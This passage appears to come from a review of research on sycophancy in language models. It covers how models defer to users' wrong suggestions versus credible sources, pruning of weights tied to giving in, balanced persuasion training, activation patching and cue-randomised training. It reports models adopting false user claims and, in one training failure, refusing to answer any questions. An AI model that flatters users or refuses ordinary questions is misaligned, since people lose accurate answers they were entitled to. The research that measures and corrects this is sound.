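The models also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate (20%, 50% or 90% correct). On a question with ten options, the usual format of this benchmark, Bayes' rule would multiply the odds of the named option by 2.25, 9 and 81. Even the 20% source is better than a random guess, so some movement towards it is reasonable. The models moved in the right direction, but the test can't show whether they moved by the right amount, because nobody knows exactly how confident each model was to begin with.

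Shapira and colleagues also tested whether models agree in order to please the user. In one version of the prompt, they told the model that the user would see its answer and could respond, and in the other that only a private grader would see it. In both, they said that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's wrong suggestion changed the answers by similar amounts in the two versions. To check that the models had understood who would see the answer, the researchers added a small game in which the best move depended on it.

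This is good evidence that the models were not adjusting their answers to their audience, but weaker evidence about how they learned to agree. A model that learned to agree because human raters rewarded agreement might still agree when no rater is present.

A model may also follow a user's claim without having weighed it. *Not One Belief* (2026) separates the effect of a user's disagreement from the effect of the particular answer the user proposes, and reports that for short factual answers the proposed answer accounts for almost all of the effect. Gemma 2 2B often picked an option named by someone who said they were "almost certainly wrong", so it seems to have been responding mainly to the option's appearance in the prompt. Frontier models evidently take more account of the source.

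### Less sycophantic or just harder to move

In the comparison where users swayed Opus 5 much less than Sonnet 5, half of the claims corrected a wrong answer and half contradicted a right one. Opus adopted suggestions from credible sources only slightly more often than suggestions from users (27% compared with 21%). Sonnet adopted 98% of suggestions from credible sources and 78% of those from users.

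Accuracy can't show which model behaved better here. The claims were split evenly between true and false, so a model that adopted all of them and a model that adopted none would both be right half the time. The prompts described the sources as trustworthy, which should have moved Opus more than it did, but Opus may have had stronger grounds for its original answers. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that differences in confidence could produce the pattern across models.

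Comparing a model with itself avoids this problem. The anti-sycophancy prompts mentioned only the user, but they also reduced deference to credible sources such as textbooks. The drops in deference to users and to sources had a correlation of 0.87 among frontier models and 0.90 among open models.

The prompts in these tests asked for only an option letter. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that when a model can't finish reasoning, sycophancy and self-correction behave like two results of a single tendency to change the answer, so suppressing one suppresses the other. When the model has room to reason, the two no longer rise and fall together, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. They may therefore be most closely linked in the short-answer format that most experiments on invariance have used, including the comparison of four consistency methods.

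### A thousand weights that do both jobs

Correlated behaviour could still come from separate mechanisms, so Shapira and colleagues looked for weights that both behaviours need. They collected 512 examples in which Llama-3.1-8B gave in to a user, and another 512 for Qwen2.5-7B. They then scored each weight w by the average of:

−w × ∂ℓ/∂w

Here ℓ is the loss on the reply that gives in. The score estimates how much that loss would rise, and so how much less likely the reply would become, if w were set to zero. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, and set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the remaining weights to zero, or about one weight in ten million.

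The pruned models gave in less often, including on a new dataset and under kinds of pressure absent from the examples used to choose which weights to prune, such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by an option. Reading, factual knowledge and coding stayed close to their original levels. But the models also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tools, even when these would have corrected a mistake. The examples had not included any outside sources.

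The pruned models could still learn arbitrary labels from a few examples in the prompt, so pruning had weakened their response to claims about the answer without damaging their use of context in general.

The researchers selected 1,000 weights again, using only cases where a model followed a reliable outside source, and about a third matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection on fresh examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, which is a realistic maximum. So the two behaviours share a substantial portion of their weights but not all of them, which leaves some hope of changing one without the other. The pruning did not consistently reduce excessive praise or validation, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that these are separate behaviours.

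Consistency training on prompts that contain only users' opinions may also change how a model treats documents and search results. A test that varies only what users say would miss this.

### Training on good and bad persuasion together

The obvious remedy is to put both behaviours into the training data. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, generated such data by having two small models debate trivia questions. At each turn a model wrote several alternative replies, for instance one that argued from logic and another that appealed to emotion, or one inclined to accept and another inclined to resist. The result was a tree of possible conversations up to four turns deep. They scored each reply y by:

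s(y) = correct(y) + sum of s(y′) over the replies y′ that directly follow it

The first term is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. A reply also earns credit for later correct answers. A reply such as "I disagree" can therefore score well without giving an answer, if it leads the other model to the right one.

Training then favoured the higher-scoring of two alternative replies. Examples of resisting outnumbered examples of accepting, so the researchers discarded some of the resisting examples to balance the two. The table shows accuracy on new debates, half of which pushed from a right answer towards a wrong one and half from a wrong answer towards a right one.

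| Model and training | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 25.3% | 65.6% | 45.4% |
| Mistral-7B, resisting only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 43.6% |
| Mistral-7B, balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, none | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

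The trade-off is clearest in Mistral. Training it only to resist raised one score by 39 points and lowered the other by 43, while balanced training kept most of both. The larger Llama model's result after resist-only training partly reflects a training failure, since some runs produced a model that refused to answer any questions.

Balanced training also eliminated the drop in accuracy when a user merely expressed doubt. The original 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1% when it was asked "Are you sure?". With balanced training, its accuracy was 73.2% before the question and 73.4% after it.

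Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then examined what influenced whether the trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model switched answers. In 96% of cases, the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative correctly predicted whether it would switch. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference.

In terms of Bayes' rule, the model had learned to use its starting probabilities, but there is no sign that it had learned to use r, the speaker's reliability. Using starting probabilities is enough for the model to accept a correction it can recognise as plausible once it hears it, but would not help when an expert knows the answer and the model has no idea. The training also needs an answer key, which consistency training was designed to avoid.

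### Keeping the evidence and removing the pressure

*Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) focuses on speaker reliability. In each test problem, the model must work out which of two possible facts is true. Both are equally likely at the start, and the clues have stated strengths, so the correct probability is always known. A user then disagrees with the model's answer. The prompt describes the user either as a reliable witness or as one whose reports are random, which determines whether the same disagreement is evidence or only pressure.

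Qwen2.5-7B made little use of the description of the witness. It switched its answer 60% of the time when a reliable witness disagreed and 54% when a random one did. The 3-billion-parameter version switched 92% of the time in both cases. When the clues changed to favour the other answer, the 7B model switched 98% of the time, which suggests that it could follow evidence well but couldn't tell when a user's word was evidence.

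Yang and Yeung corrected this by running the model a second time on a prompt that left out the pressure but kept all the genuine evidence. They then copied the model's internal state at the point of decision, in layers 24 to 27 of 28, from the second run into the original one. With this edit, the model resisted pressure and accepted evidence essentially every time.

Much of that success is built in, because whoever writes the second prompt has already decided which statements count as evidence. The paper therefore describes the method as an upper bound, not a finished solution. A version that needs only one run resisted pressure 73% of the time and accepted evidence 97% of the time. Fine-tuning the model only to resist pressure produced resistance that carried over to new forms of pressure, but reduced its acceptance of evidence to 1%. Fine-tuning it both to resist pressure and to accept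 evidence matched the edit on both measures.

The same idea could make activation matching more selective. ACT produces its clean prompt by deleting the user's whole statement. A trainer could instead delete only the part that shouldn't count as evidence, such as repeated insistence, and leave the user's reasons and track record in both prompts. This works if the two parts are in separate sentences, but it is harder with "I have taught energy engineering for twenty years, and I believe the answer is A", where the same words supply both the evidence and the pressure.

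### Cues that are right half the time

*Making Bias Non-Predictive* instead makes the cue uninformative during training. Each question has two options, and a claim such as "90% of people choose X" points to the correct one exactly half the time, so by Bayes' rule it should not affect the model's answer. The stated aim is output invariance, so this method trains a model to ignore cues rather than judge them, but on data where ignoring them is the right policy.

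Rewards are based on the answer key, and a correct answer earns 1 point. If the user's claim is wrong, the model gains another 0.5 for answering correctly and loses 0.5 for following the claim. If the claim is right, the model loses 0.3 for a wrong answer and earns nothing extra for agreeing. As stated, these rewards favour disagreement, because a model with no idea of the answer would average 0.6 by going against the claim and 0.25 by following it. The trained model did not become contrary, since wrong claims still lowered its accuracy.

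On test questions from new subjects, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B changed as follows.

| Claim in the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 84.4% |
| Correct | 83.8% | 91.9% |
| Wrong | 70.1% | 83.3% |

Before training, a correct claim from the user raised accuracy about as much as a wrong one lowered it. After training, a correct claim still raised accuracy by 7.5 points, while a wrong one lowered it by only 1.1. This looks more like selectivity than invariance. Results were less favourable on the validation questions, which came from the training subjects. Accuracy there was 80.8% without a claim, 78.3% with a correct one and 68.7% with a wrong one.

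Training only on wrong claims made the model keep its original choice more often when a claim was wrong (84.2%, up from 63.6%) but less often when it was correct (71.2%, down from 90.4%), because the model had learned to avoid whichever answer the claim named. Irpan and colleagues also trained only on wrong suggestions, but their targets were the model's own answers to prompts without the suggestion, so their data did not reward avoidance in the same way.

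The model still used expert endorsements after training. When an authority endorsed the correct answer, accuracy rose from 84.7% before training to 89.3% after it, although accuracy without the endorsement hardly changed. A model that ignored authority would have gained nothing from the endorsement. Resistance to false authority also improved slightly, from 68.5% to 72.9%, so greater deference alone doesn't explain the gain.

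### When ignoring the user is the right policy

The Bayes example can also be used to defend invariance. If a cue is no better than chance, a model should ignore it, and an invariance objective trains the model to do so without an answer key. Names on résumés meet this condition by rule, as do party loyalties on questions of fact and the author's identity when a model marks an essay. Training a model to weigh each of these cues would teach it to make a judgement it never needs to make.

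A cue's reliability can also depend on how models treat it. Anyone can claim to have taught engineering for twenty years. If such claims reliably changed answers, people who wanted a particular answer would have a reason to make them even when they were false, and the claims would soon become less reliable. This is much less of a problem for evidence that a model can check, such as an argument or a document. A developer might therefore reasonably train a model to ignore unsupported credentials but still consider the reasons that come with them.

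Another argument for leaving the user's view out of the answer applies even when the user is well informed. People often ask a model for a second opinion when they already have their own. In the four-option example, the user's suggestion and the model's knowledge together favour the second option over the first by 2.7 to 1. If the model reports those odds and the user takes them as independent confirmation, the user will count their own opinion twice and arrive at about 12 to 1. Leaving the user's view out avoids this, provided the user knows it was left out. If they assume the model has already taken their view into account, they will give that view too little weight.
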